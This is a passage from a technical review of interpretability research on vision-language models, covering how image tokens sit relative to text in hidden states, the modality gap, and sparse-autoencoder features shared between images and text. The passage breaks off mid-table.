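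In the nine controlled models, the image tokens also changed little after they entered the language model. Their cosine similarity to their input state was often above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Most of the translation into the language model's representations had already happened in the connector. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the image tokens' similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers.

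Vector length may explain some of this stability. The same addition to the residual stream turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by about half a degree. In Krojer and colleagues' models, image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong et al., 2026) tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5 by shrinking the image tokens' vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text, and the model understood images less well. The paper also retrained the model with image tokens entering at a later layer. Its average score over several groups of benchmarks was 53.3 when they entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original. This suggests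 that a model can be trained to do without the early layers for image tokens, but not that those layers do nothing in the original model.

### Tokens without a readable meaning

An average over all image tokens can hide large differences between them. Fan and colleagues grouped the tokens of LLaVA-1.5 by similarity as they left the connector, putting two tokens together if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9. They distinguish three kinds:

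- *Dead tokens* form the largest group, about 30% of an image's tokens. They are almost the same in every picture, and the closest vocabulary entries are punctuation or fragments of words.
- *Sink tokens* are also nearly identical across pictures. Some have unusually large values in the image encoder, and others attract a great deal of attention in the language model without carrying much content.
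- *Alive tokens* are the remaining 60% or so. They vary with the picture and lie closer to the text embeddings.

Removing all the dead tokens raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sink tokens made almost no difference.

The 60% figure should not be applied to image tokens in general. The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports nearly the same clusters in the larger LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder, but no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. Much of the redundancy probably comes from the older CLIP encoder.

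"Dead" may also be too strong a word. In *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that Fan and colleagues' shortcut of sorting tokens by their nearest vocabulary entry misclassified many sink tokens as alive. They then studied three methods that speed up LLaVA-1.5 by discarding half of its image tokens. Protecting the dead tokens from removal improved results by 0.93% on average with one method and made almost no difference with the other two. Each dead token received little attention, but together they received about as much as the alive tokens. The effect on accuracy is small, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that dead tokens carry useful image content, but it does show that removing tokens with no readable meaning can lower accuracy.

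Alive tokens can hold more content than one word. Fan and colleagues made 70 test images in which an object or a few characters fit inside a single patch. LLaVA-1.5 recognized six of the objects and gave the right color and number for five of them. It could also read "Jack" from a single patch. Six objects is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because nothing in training limits an image token to a single concept.

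### Training patches to stay readable

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a direct reward for readable image tokens to the usual training. Their method needs training images with a box drawn around an object and a word *v* for it, such as "cat". Let *B* be the image tokens inside the box, *O* the tokens outside it, and *p*(*v* | *s*) the probability that the logit lens gives to *v* at token *s*. The added loss is

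L = − average over s in B of log p(v | s) − average over s in O of log(1 − p(v | s))

The first term penalizes tokens inside the box for a low probability of "cat". A probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. The second term penalizes tokens outside the box for a high probability of "cat". Esmaeilkhani and Latecki computed this loss at the last layer, multiplied it by 0.5 and added it to the usual loss for predicting text.

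To separate the effect of the added loss from that of further training, they also fine-tuned the same models without it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without the loss | Fine-tuned with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between logit-lens map and object (RefCOCOg) | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy on whether an object is present (POPE) | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
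| Median error when pointing to an object's center | 7.07 pixels | 6.95 pixels | 6.30 pixels |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 80.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% |

The readout improved by more than 11 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on general questions rose by 0.3. Patches can therefore become much more readable without lowering accuracy, but the model evidently did not need readable final states to answer most questions. No later layer uses those states, so the loss can affect answers only by changing the network's weights.

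This kind of training also makes logit lens results harder to interpret. If the lens clearly gives "cat" at the patches that show a cat, the model might be using that information to answer, or the added loss may only have trained it to produce that output there.

### What the 68% figure measures

Results for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, range from about 2% to about 60%, depending on the test:

| Study | Reference vectors | What counts as a match | Result |
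|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Input embeddings | The label of the object that the token covers | About 2% of object tokens at the input, 10% after layer 7 |
| Neo and colleagues | Output vocabulary | The object's label as the top word, at each image's best layer | 23.7% of object tokens |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in captions | At least one of five words accepted by the judge | Between 55% and 62% of all image tokens |

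Krojer and colleagues used the same judge for all three methods, so their own comparison shows that the reference vectors account for a large part of the difference. The rest comes from what counts as a match. Five attempts are more likely to produce a fitting word than one, and "wheel" or "street" can fit a patch that the annotators labeled "bus".

The red box also makes a match easier because it covers nine patches, so a word can count as concrete even if it describes only a neighboring patch. A global word can count even if it names something outside the box. Since the encoder mixes information between patches, such a match may correctly describe what the token contains. But a token can then be called "interpretable" without describing its own patch, as long as it has some recognizable connection with the picture. Concrete words made up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the accepted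 words.

Two of Krojer and colleagues' side experiments suggest how high a score can be without much specific content. After 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, the judge still accepted 12% of tokens. In the model trained on "top" and "bottom", it accepted 38%, largely because of generic words. The 68% average is well above both figures, but the two larger models' 33% to 35% falls between them, so it is hard to tell how closely their matches relate to particular patches.

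The descriptions also depend on the stored captions, which come from Visual Genome, a collection of short phrases about parts of photographs, such as "the door of a pickup truck". A medical scan or an unfamiliar cultural object may have no good match in it. The number of captions matters less. In a test on three models, using 1% of the collection gave a score of 67%, compared with 72% for all of it.

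Krojer and colleagues had another language model rewrite the best captions for 20 image tokens over six rounds, keeping the versions that matched each token most closely. For one token, "grand arched beige building" replaced "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", raising the similarity from 0.415 to 0.463. In seven of the 20 cases, the new best match ended on a different word from the original. Even the improved similarity is far from 1, so the closest sentence leaves much of the image token's direction unexplained.

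*Encoded but Unused* (2026) ranks the whole vocabulary at each image token. It compares tokens inside an object's box with those outside it to look for evidence of both the object and its attribute, such as "bus" and "red". This method can detect a word that ranks too low for a top-five list, but only if the researcher already knows which word to look for.

None of this shows that the model uses the word-like content. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether or how their descriptions affect the model's behavior. Neo and colleagues did change a model's behavior by deleting tokens, but they deleted whole tokens, not just the part that resembles a word.

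### What a nearest sentence leaves out

The words closest to an object's image tokens may not show where the object is. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens at the language model's input. Every token kept the same vector, so the closest words at that point would have been the same, in a different order. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 listed objects correctly in 62.4% of cases after the shuffle, compared with 58.1% before, but its success at drawing a box around an object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%.

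The order of the sequence evidently supplies much of the information about location, but the tokens themselves also contain some. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to test how well it could recover the tokens' positions. They conclude that the connector's output retains traces of position, that the corners are especially strong reference points, and that the language model uses these to reconstruct an approximate grid. In a grid of 24 by 24, a phrase such as "on the left" in a caption would describe a location only very coarsely.

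A list of words for an object's patches also leaves out how the object's parts are arranged. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled only the tokens within an object, LLaVA-1.5's bounding boxes were as accurate as before, which suggests that they depended on which patches belonged to the object but not on how those patches fit together. The same shuffling cut InternVL3.5's success rate from 72.6% to 37.7%. Both models could still name the object.

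Words for shape and texture each made up less than 1% of LatentLens matches in the nine controlled models. Color words made up 5% to 6% in the early layers and about 3% in the later ones, while nouns made up nearly half. Image tokens may still contain much about shape, because most of the stored phrases are about objects, and a token that encodes both "clock" and "round" may match a sentence about clocks.

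The words closest to a patch can omit information that a model's answer depends on. Fan and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of the digit 9 on a colored background and asked for the color of the digit. Its answer was "green". At the digit's own patch, the closest words were "nine", "number" and "integer", and nothing related to green appeared at any layer. Recoloring the digit blue did not change the answer, but changing the background did. The color in the answer came from the surrounding patches, so reading only the digit's patch would not have revealed the source of the mistake.

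Depth, the distance of things from the camera, is another example. *CueClash* (2026) used linear regression probes to recover depth from the hidden states of two models, and also asked the models to draw maps of the scenes. The probes recovered far more of the three-dimensional layout than the maps showed. A person could describe such a layout as "the chair is behind the table", but the probes recover depth as a number, and no vocabulary entry stands for a particular distance.

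*VLMs Need Words* (2026) compared how well models match shapes and faces with and without familiar names. The models did much better with the nameable ones, and the logit lens recovered their names. It produced fewer distinct words for the unnameable ones. Further training on the matching task improved performance without relying on names, so the difficulty was not a fixed limit of the models. A model can therefore learn to use visual detail that a vocabulary readout cannot label.

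## Whether images and text occupy separate regions

LatentLens returns the closest text state for any image token, even if the two are far apart. Each image token could therefore match a fitting word even if image tokens as a group lie far from the text. Researchers call this separation the geometric modality gap. It differs from the performance gap, which is the loss of accuracy when a model receives the same content as an image instead of text.

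### The gap in CLIP

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described the geometric gap, in CLIP and similar models. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a single vector of length 1. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. One might therefore expect a photograph of a bus and the caption "a red bus" to end up close together.

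Liang and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector for 5,000 captioned photographs:

gap = ‖(1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector for picture *i* and yᵢ is the vector for its caption. The gap was 0.82, on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. A plot showed the pictures and captions in two completely separate regions. Models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences showed the same separation.

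Two groups of vectors can only be this separate if each fills a small part of the space. In CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two pictures and 0.51 between two captions, while vectors spread evenly in all directions would average near 0. Researchers call a group of vectors that all point in roughly the same direction a narrow cone.

An encoder's vectors fall within a narrow cone even before training. In an image network with random weights, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for two pictures was 0.99. When Liang and colleagues gave the same data to 25 copies of a network, each with different random weights, each copy produced a different cone. Two encoders therefore start out apart even if they process identical inputs. The cones seem to be caused by the nonlinear steps between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Random networks without these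 steps showed little of this narrowing.

Liang and colleagues found that contrastive training keeps the image and text groups a certain distance apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes this gap to the contrastive method itself, because a gap remained after training in a simulated ideal case without the separate starting cones or several other suspected causes.

Narrowing the gap does not always improve performance. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's results on several classification tests by widening it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two studies that found narrowing the gap after training can lower performance. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) found no clear relation between the size of the gap and performance, but concluded that the gap makes models less robust to changes such as rephrased text.

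### Separate cones inside a language model

CLIP's encoders share no layers, whereas a multimodal language model processes images and words with the same ones. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, tested whether this brings them together. They connected image, video and audio encoders to language models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and left the language models unchanged. After each layer ℓ, they averaged the hidden states *p* at the image positions and the hidden states *t* of the matching caption, and compared the averages:

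similarity(ℓ) = cos(average of p, average of t)

Similarity between images and text was much lower than similarity within either group. Video and audio had their own cones too. The image, video and audio states also had longer vectors than the text states and changed less from layer to layer. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports the same pattern for PaliGemma. Shukor and Cord conclude that the model does not completely translate these inputs into text.

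The model uses many of the same weights for inputs that occupy separate regions. Shukor and Cord selected the 50% or 70% of weights that mattered most for each task and measured the overlap, defined as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.69 for two sets of questions about images, 0.67 for image questions and audio captions, and 0.65 for image questions and plain text. Random selections of these sizes would overlap by 0.33 to 0.54.

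Shukor and Cord also compared individual tokens. For each picture and caption, they measured the similarity between the closest image token and word, and found that it rose with depth. Some image tokens can evidently move closer to text while the image and text averages stay far apart. Models with higher similarity tended to do better on tasks and to describe fewer objects that weren't in the picture, though similarity may not be the cause.

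### A large gap with matching structure

A small example shows how two groups of states can be far apart and still have the same structure. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the image states are the text states shifted by (10, 10):

| | Text state | Image state |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (10, 10) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (11, 10) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (10, 11) |

The two averages are √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, while no two states within a group are more than 1.4 apart. The cat image is 14.1 from the text state for "cat" but only 13.5 from those for "dog" and "car", so a search for the nearest text state returns the wrong word. Subtracting each group's average from its members makes the two groups coincide, and every image then matches its word.

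Centered kernel alignment (CKA) builds this subtraction in. Let X hold the image states, one per row, and Y the matching text states in the same order, both after subtracting the group's average. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of inner products between every two items in a group. Then

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

For tables like these, tr(KL) means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. In the example, both groups give this table:

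| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| Dog | −1/9 | 5/9 | −4/9 |
| Car | −1/9 | −4/9 | 5/9 |

K and L are identical, so all three sums are 10/9 and CKA is 1, the highest possible score, despite the large gap.

Subtracting the averages may not restore the matches, even when CKA is 1. If the image states are also rotated by 90 degrees around their average, the inner products stay the same, so CKA is still 1. But after the subtraction, the cat image is closest to "dog", the dog image to "car" and the car image to "cat". A classifier trained on text states would fail on these image states, even though the relations between cat, dog and car are intact.

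Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, found similar hidden agreement in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For 1,000 kinds of object, they tried to match a photograph, the written name and a picture of the written name by the cosine similarity of their averaged hidden states. In several tests at middle layers, only 0.4% to 0.7% of the matches were correct, compared with 0.1% by chance. They then divided the hidden states into 8,192 local neighborhoods and described each state by its neighborhoods and its place within them. With these descriptions, more than 27% of matches in the same tests were correct. However, LLaVA stayed below 5% when matching photographs to pictures of the written name.

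### How the point of entry affects separation

In these experiments the image tokens were in the same sequence as the words. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared this design with the two forms of layer-by-layer injection (cross-attention blocks, and extra keys and values). All three designs used the same training data and settings, with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared the regions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the smallest model's states along the top three directions. When the sequence included image tokens, images and text formed separate cones in the middle layers, which merged by the last layers. In the other two designs, the image features stayed apart from the text at every layer.

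This difference arises because layer-by-layer injection uses a separate connector to give each layer its own version of the encoder's output. Any changes the language model makes to the image features in one layer don't carry over to the next.

Putting image tokens in the sequence gave the best results overall. Adding extra keys and values came close, while cross-attention blocks did much worse. The advantage was largest for reading text in images and for video. A word in a scanned document can span several patches, and an event in a video can span several frames. Image tokens in the sequence can attend to one another and combine these pieces, unlike features injected layer by layer.

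Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested one explanation by removing the finest spatial detail from the image states. They treated the states as a grid and filtered out the highest frequencies, the sharpest changes between neighboring patches, in a quarter of the layers at a time. This hurt the in-sequence design most, mainly on text and charts and in the middle layers. It had less effect on the version with extra keys and values, and almost none on the one with cross-attention blocks.

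Fine detail therefore accounts for at least part of the advantage in reading text. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that moving image representations closer to the text region also helps, but only as a hypothesis, which the experiment did not test. The comparison also somewhat favors the in-sequence design, because it uses much more computation per pass through the data and all models trained for the same number of passes.

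The merging in the last layers may also be less complete than the plots suggest, since states that overlap along three directions can be separate along others. Kachko and colleagues counted a neighborhood as mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% or more of its states:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% (layer 8) | 0.6% (layer 16) | 5.7% (layer 29) |
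| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7% (layer 9) | 0.7% (layer 18) | 1.5% (layer 27) |

Mixing increased with depth in LLaVA, but even at layer 29 about 94% of neighborhoods contained mainly images or mainly text. In Qwen3-VL, the share of mixed neighborhoods was highest at the earliest of the three layers. Kachko and colleagues link this to the image features that DeepStack adds in the first layers.

LLaVA can use a concept from the text region even when it appears at an image position. At layer 8, where no neighborhood was mixed, Kachko and colleagues gave the model a plain gray image and moved the states at the image positions partway toward the center of a neighborhood. They scored the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the neighborhood's concept. The median score was 1.24 for text neighborhoods and 1.31 for image neighborhoods. These scores use the intervention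 strength that worked best for each concept, so a typical intervention would score lower.

### Removing a shared text direction

The shift toward the text region may also cause errors. *When Language Overwrites Vision* attributes some mistaken descriptions to "over-alignment", in which image tokens take on general properties of text that are unrelated to the picture.

The paper's remedy is the removal step that turned commas and articles into words such as "bench" in the logit lens. It applies PCA to the tokens of captions from the training data. This gives an average text vector *m* and directions k₁, k₂ and so on, in order of how much the text varies along them. The first few directions were nearly the same for different collections of text, which suggests that they reflect text in general and not particular topics. The method then changes each image token *v*:

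v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

The sum covers only the top few directions. Suppose the top direction is (1, 0), the average text vector is (4, 0) and an image token is (7, 2). The token exceeds the average by 3 along this direction, and subtracting that excess gives (4, 2).

The formula sets the first coordinate to the text average, not to zero. It therefore removes the differences between image tokens along the chosen directions but does not necessarily move the tokens away from text, so the name "over-alignment" is somewhat misleading. The improvement may come from removing variation that has little to do with the picture.

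Applying the method without further training reduced mistakes in two models:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention an absent object | 35.2% → 29.8% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| Objects in the picture that the captions mention | 67.1% → 67.5% | 77.9% → 75.1% |
| Score on whether an object is present (POPE) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |

Part of LLaVA's improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects, since its captions also left out more of the objects that were in the image. The POPE score rose slightly in both models, and this explanation fits that rise less well because the model has to answer yes or no about each object.

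Linear probes for 80 kinds of object also did better at every layer after the direction was removed. Removing a direction cannot add information, so the image tokens must already have encoded the objects in a form that was harder for the probes to use.

The result seems to conflict with Shukor and Cord's finding that models with more similar image and text states make fewer mistakes of this kind. Both can be true if it helps when an image of a bench resembles the word "bench", but doesn't help when every image token varies along the directions common to all text.

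### A proof about shared vocabularies

A model might avoid the gap if images and words shared one vocabulary from the start. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, offer a mathematical argument for this. They divide the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group:

Δ = ‖c_A − c_B‖ / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/2)

Here c_A and c_B are the averages for two kinds of input, and σ² is the variance per coordinate. Dividing the distance by the spread lets us compare models whose vectors differ in length. In the example with cats, dogs and cars, the distance is 14.1 and the spread is 0.47, so Δ is 30.

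The first step of the proof concerns embeddings. It assumes that in a model with one vocabulary, the embeddings of both kinds of token are random draws from the same bell-shaped distribution. Their averages then differ only by chance, and the expected gap is roughly

Δ ≈ √(d (1/|V_A| + 1/|V_B|))

where *d* is the length of the vectors and |V_A| and |V_B| are the numbers of tokens of each kind. The gap approaches zero as both numbers go to infinity. With a separate encoder, the two distributions generally have different averages, so adding more tokens does not close the gap.

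The second step extends this to later layers by assuming that each layer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor *B*. After ℓ layers, the distance between the averages is then at most *B*^ℓ times the original distance, so if it starts at zero, it stays at zero.

The proof's assumptions limit what it shows about real models. The most important is that both kinds of token have the same average embedding. Random initialization can produce this, but training then changes the embeddings, and nothing keeps the averages equal. Real vocabularies are also finite, and with 15,625 tokens of one kind, 150,000 of the other and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the formula gives a gap of about 0.38 even before training. If *B* were 2, the bound on the distance after 28 layers would be about 270 million times the initial value, so it would rule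 out almost nothing.

The second step also treats the average of a layer's outputs as the output for the average input, but the two can differ when the layer is nonlinear. Suppose one group consists of the numbers −1 and 1, the other of −2 and 2, and a layer takes absolute values. This layer never increases the distance between two numbers, so it meets the Lipschitz condition with *B* = 1. Both groups have an average of 0 before the layer, but their averages are 1 and 2 after it, so the layer has created a gap between them.

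Li and colleagues tested their idea on DNA, which already consists of discrete letters, to avoid the errors that come from turning pictures into codes. They added a token for each six-letter piece of DNA to Qwen3-1.7B and compared this model, One Tokenizer, with three that used a separate DNA encoder:

| Model | Accuracy on disease questions | Average score on 18 DNA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One Tokenizer | 99.3% | 0.62 |
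| BioReason | 88.4% | 0.54 |
| SeqCLIP | 87.5% | 0.56 |
| ChatNT | 46.9% | 0.55 |

The average in the last column does not show the large differences between tasks. One Tokenizer did best on 10 of the 18 tasks, and ChatNT did best on the other 8, some by a wide margin. Training also differed, since Li and colleagues updated all the weights of One Tokenizer but only small added matrices in SeqCLIP. The smaller gap may therefore not be the only reason for the better results.

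One Tokenizer had a much smaller gap than the other models at every layer. In the first 20 layers of the models with encoders, almost none of a DNA token's 100 nearest neighbors were text. However, Li and colleagues measured both the gap and the neighbors after reducing the states to two dimensions with PCA, so their results would not show separation along other directions. They did not test images, which they left for future work.

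### Models trained on images from the start

Chameleon comes closer to a test of this idea on images. It has one vocabulary for image codes and words and learned both from scratch, as did a later model, Emu3. In *The Narrow Gate* (2024), Serra, Ortu and colleagues compared these two models with four built on existing language models, using 10,000 captioned photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between image and text states. They also clustered the states without using labels for image or text, then scored the clusters for homogeneity, where 1 means every cluster contains only images or only text.

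| Model | Similarity between image and text states | Homogeneity of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) | Below 0.10 at every layer | 1 at every layer |
| Emu3 | 0.2 in early layers, falling to 0 | 1 at every layer |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.2 in early layers, rising to 0.5 | Nearly 1, falling to about 0.6 |

The models with a shared vocabulary, Chameleon and Emu3, kept images and text apart to the end, while the model with a separate image encoder brought them closer together. A simple reading of the theorem would predict the opposite. Chameleon and Emu3 could still answer questions about images, passing much of the information to the text through a single token that marks the end of the image.

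Serra and colleagues' comparison does not establish why image and text states stay separate in Chameleon and Emu3. Learning to generate images is probably not enough to cause the separation, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images, and their image and text states mixed in late layers. But Janus and VILA-U started from text models, and their image encoders had also learned from text. Neither was true of Chameleon and Emu3, so either difference could explain the separation.

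Speech shows a similar separation. In *Mixture-of-Transformers*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Chameleon with added speech codes and found that text, speech and images formed distinct clusters at layers 1, 5, 17 and 32. They then built a model that had separate weights for each kind of input but let tokens of every kind attend to one another. With text and images, it matched the ordinary model's performance using 55.8% of the computation.

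Newer models vary in how much they separate images from text. In *Gestalt*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) plotted image and text states at layer 24 of three models. In Qwen3.8-9B-Distill, which they describe as trained from scratch on mixed data, the two partly overlapped, though much of the text remained separate. In Lumina-DiMOO, which uses one vocabulary for words and image codes, they were clearly separate. Their own model, Gestalt, also has a shared vocabulary, but its image and text states were more thoroughly mixed. The comparison is only visual and covers a single layer.

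Gestalt's first four layers have separate feed-forward networks for images and text, and the two exchange information only through 32 additional tokens. The later layers are fully shared. Both Gestalt and Lumina-DiMOO build on LLaDA, a text model, so Yang and colleagues could check how much multimodal training had changed its word embeddings. The CKA similarity between the original and new embeddings was 0.44 for Lumina-DiMOO and 0.99 for Gestalt. Gestalt's image and text states therefore became more mixed even though its word embeddings kept almost the same arrangement.

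## Features shared between images and text

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for individual components that images and text share. An SAE is a small network that learns to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Distances and averages compare whole hidden states, so they cannot show whether a photograph of a bus and the word "bus" share one component but differ in everything else.

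### Splitting a hidden state into features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state *x* into a list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from that list. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, give a standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are trained. The list *z* is typically 10 to 100 times as long as *x*. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt state x̂. Training minimizes

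L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose each state is two numbers and an SAE has the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "truck" and (0.6, 0.8) for "fire engine". The SAE can rebuild the state (3, 4) exactly as 3 times "red" plus 4 times "truck", or as 5 times "fire engine". The loss penalizes total activation, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it is lower with the single feature. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on its loss and training data as well as on the model.

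The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model write a label for it.

To test whether a feature responds to a concept, such as a bus, in both pictures and text, a researcher runs the model on pictures of buses and on sentences about buses, then checks whether the same feature is active at the image and text positions. The researcher also uses unrelated pictures and sentences as a control, because some features are active for almost any input. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tried a simple version of this test on LLaVA-1.5. For most of the object classes examined, the most active 1% of features for the picture overlapped with those for the text, though the paper describes this part of its work as preliminary.

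An SAE trained only on text can still have features that respond to images. *Line of Sight* (2025) cites a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that earlier researchers found in Anthropic's Claude using such an SAE. But an SAE is unlikely to learn directions specific to images from text alone, so *Line of Sight* trained its SAEs for LLaVA-NeXT on a mixture of image and text states.

### The depth at which image states fit text features

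Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used text-only SAEs to follow image tokens through a language model. They joined a CLIP image encoder to the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only the connector, a single matrix. Because the language model never changed, existing SAEs for its text states remained valid. At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured three things:

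- *Reconstruction error* is the average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖² over the image tokens *v*. It is high if the text features cannot rebuild them.
- *Sparsity* is the share of features that are active. Text activates few, so image tokens that activate many do not resemble text.
- *Matching rate* is the share of images for which GPT-4o judged that at least one of the three most active features had a label that strongly matched something in the picture.

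The matching rate excludes features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data. In the baseline, the model received the same information in writing.

All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in the early layers and fully mapped onto them by the middle-to-late layers.

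This seems to conflict with LatentLens, which found fitting words for image tokens as soon as they entered the language model. Part of the difference comes from which layers are compared. Each SAE covers one layer, so an image token at layer 1 has to fit the text features of layer 1. LatentLens also allows matches from other layers. If an image token enters the model resembling a word's representation from partway through the network, it would match well in LatentLens but poorly in Venhoff and colleagues' test.

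Vector length may also inflate the early reconstruction errors. If an image state is ten times as long as a text state and the SAE fails to reconstruct the same proportion of each, the image state's squared error is a hundred times as large. Vector length would not explain the late rise in the matching rate, because that rate depends on the features' labels.

Kravets and colleagues reproduced the late convergence in two Gemma 2 models but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where image tokens activated many features and had high reconstruction errors and a low matching rate at every layer. Yet Krojer and colleagues used LatentLens to find fitting words for most image tokens in their Llama 3 models. The studies used different versions of Llama and different connectors, but the contrast suggests that image tokens can resemble words without fitting the features of a text SAE.

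### VISTA: training the connector to fit text features

Kravets and colleagues also trained connectors to produce image tokens that fit the text features. Their method, VISTA, adds the reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting text:

L = L_text + average over chosen layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²

The image encoder, language model and SAEs stay fixed, so only the connector can reduce this error. Kravets and colleagues applied the added loss to the first five layers. Image tokens then fitted the text features from the first layer onward, including in Llama. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the added loss roughly tripled the matching rate averaged over layers.

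The matching rate counts a success if one of three labels fits anything in the picture, so it does not show that the feature is active at the right patch. Kravets and colleagues used 380 photographs to check whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for another encoder called I-JEPA, and 20% for CLIP.

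They then edited image tokens with the text features. To replace a cat with a dog, they added the "dog" direction to the tokens inside the cat's box. To remove the cat, they subtracted the "cat" direction. A language model scored the resulting descriptions of 100 photographs. A failed edit got 0, a successful edit that introduced invented details got 1, and a clean edit got 2. These are the average scores with Gemma-2-2B:

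| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary training | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary training | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The paper reports gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement, comparing VISTA using DINOv2 with the best earlier methods, which scored 1.06 and 0.99. Those methods edit features inside CLIP, so part of the gain may come from the different encoder. The comparison within the DINOv2 row is more informative because only the training differs. VISTA did not help with CLIP, probably because the "cat" feature was often active at patches that did not show the cat.

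Kravets and colleagues describe the edits as causal evidence that image tokens lie where the text features do. The claim is well supported for DINOv2 connectors trained with VISTA, but the low scores after ordinary training indicate that it does not hold for image tokens in general.

The effect on accuracy varied. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, rose from 41.0% to 51.6% with DINOv2 and Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 49.6% to 44.2% with CLIP and Gemma-2-9B.

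### Separate features for the same concept

Papadimitriou and colleagues studied encoders instead of a language model. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025), they trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the output vectors of CLIP, two similar encoders called SigLIP and SigLIP2, and a model called AIMv2 that learned by prediction. The SAEs learned from both pictures and captions. For each feature *i*, they calculated a modality score:

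score = (average zᵢ for images) / (average zᵢ for images + average zᵢ for text)

A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, 0 means only text does, and 0.5 means both do equally. Most features scored near 0 or 1. Weighting features by their activation made this pattern even stronger.

To test whether these features represent more than the difference between images and text, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to classify vectors as image or text. Many of the most active features did this well, but a substantial number did little better than chance. The directions that classified poorly are almost unrelated to the type of input, even though only one type activates each feature.

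A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector measures how much its content relates to dogs, and the second is 5 for pictures and −5 for text. A dog photograph is then (1, 5) and its caption is (1, −5). The SAE has two features, which are active only if their inner product with the vector exceeds 1:

| Feature direction | Dog photograph | Dog caption |
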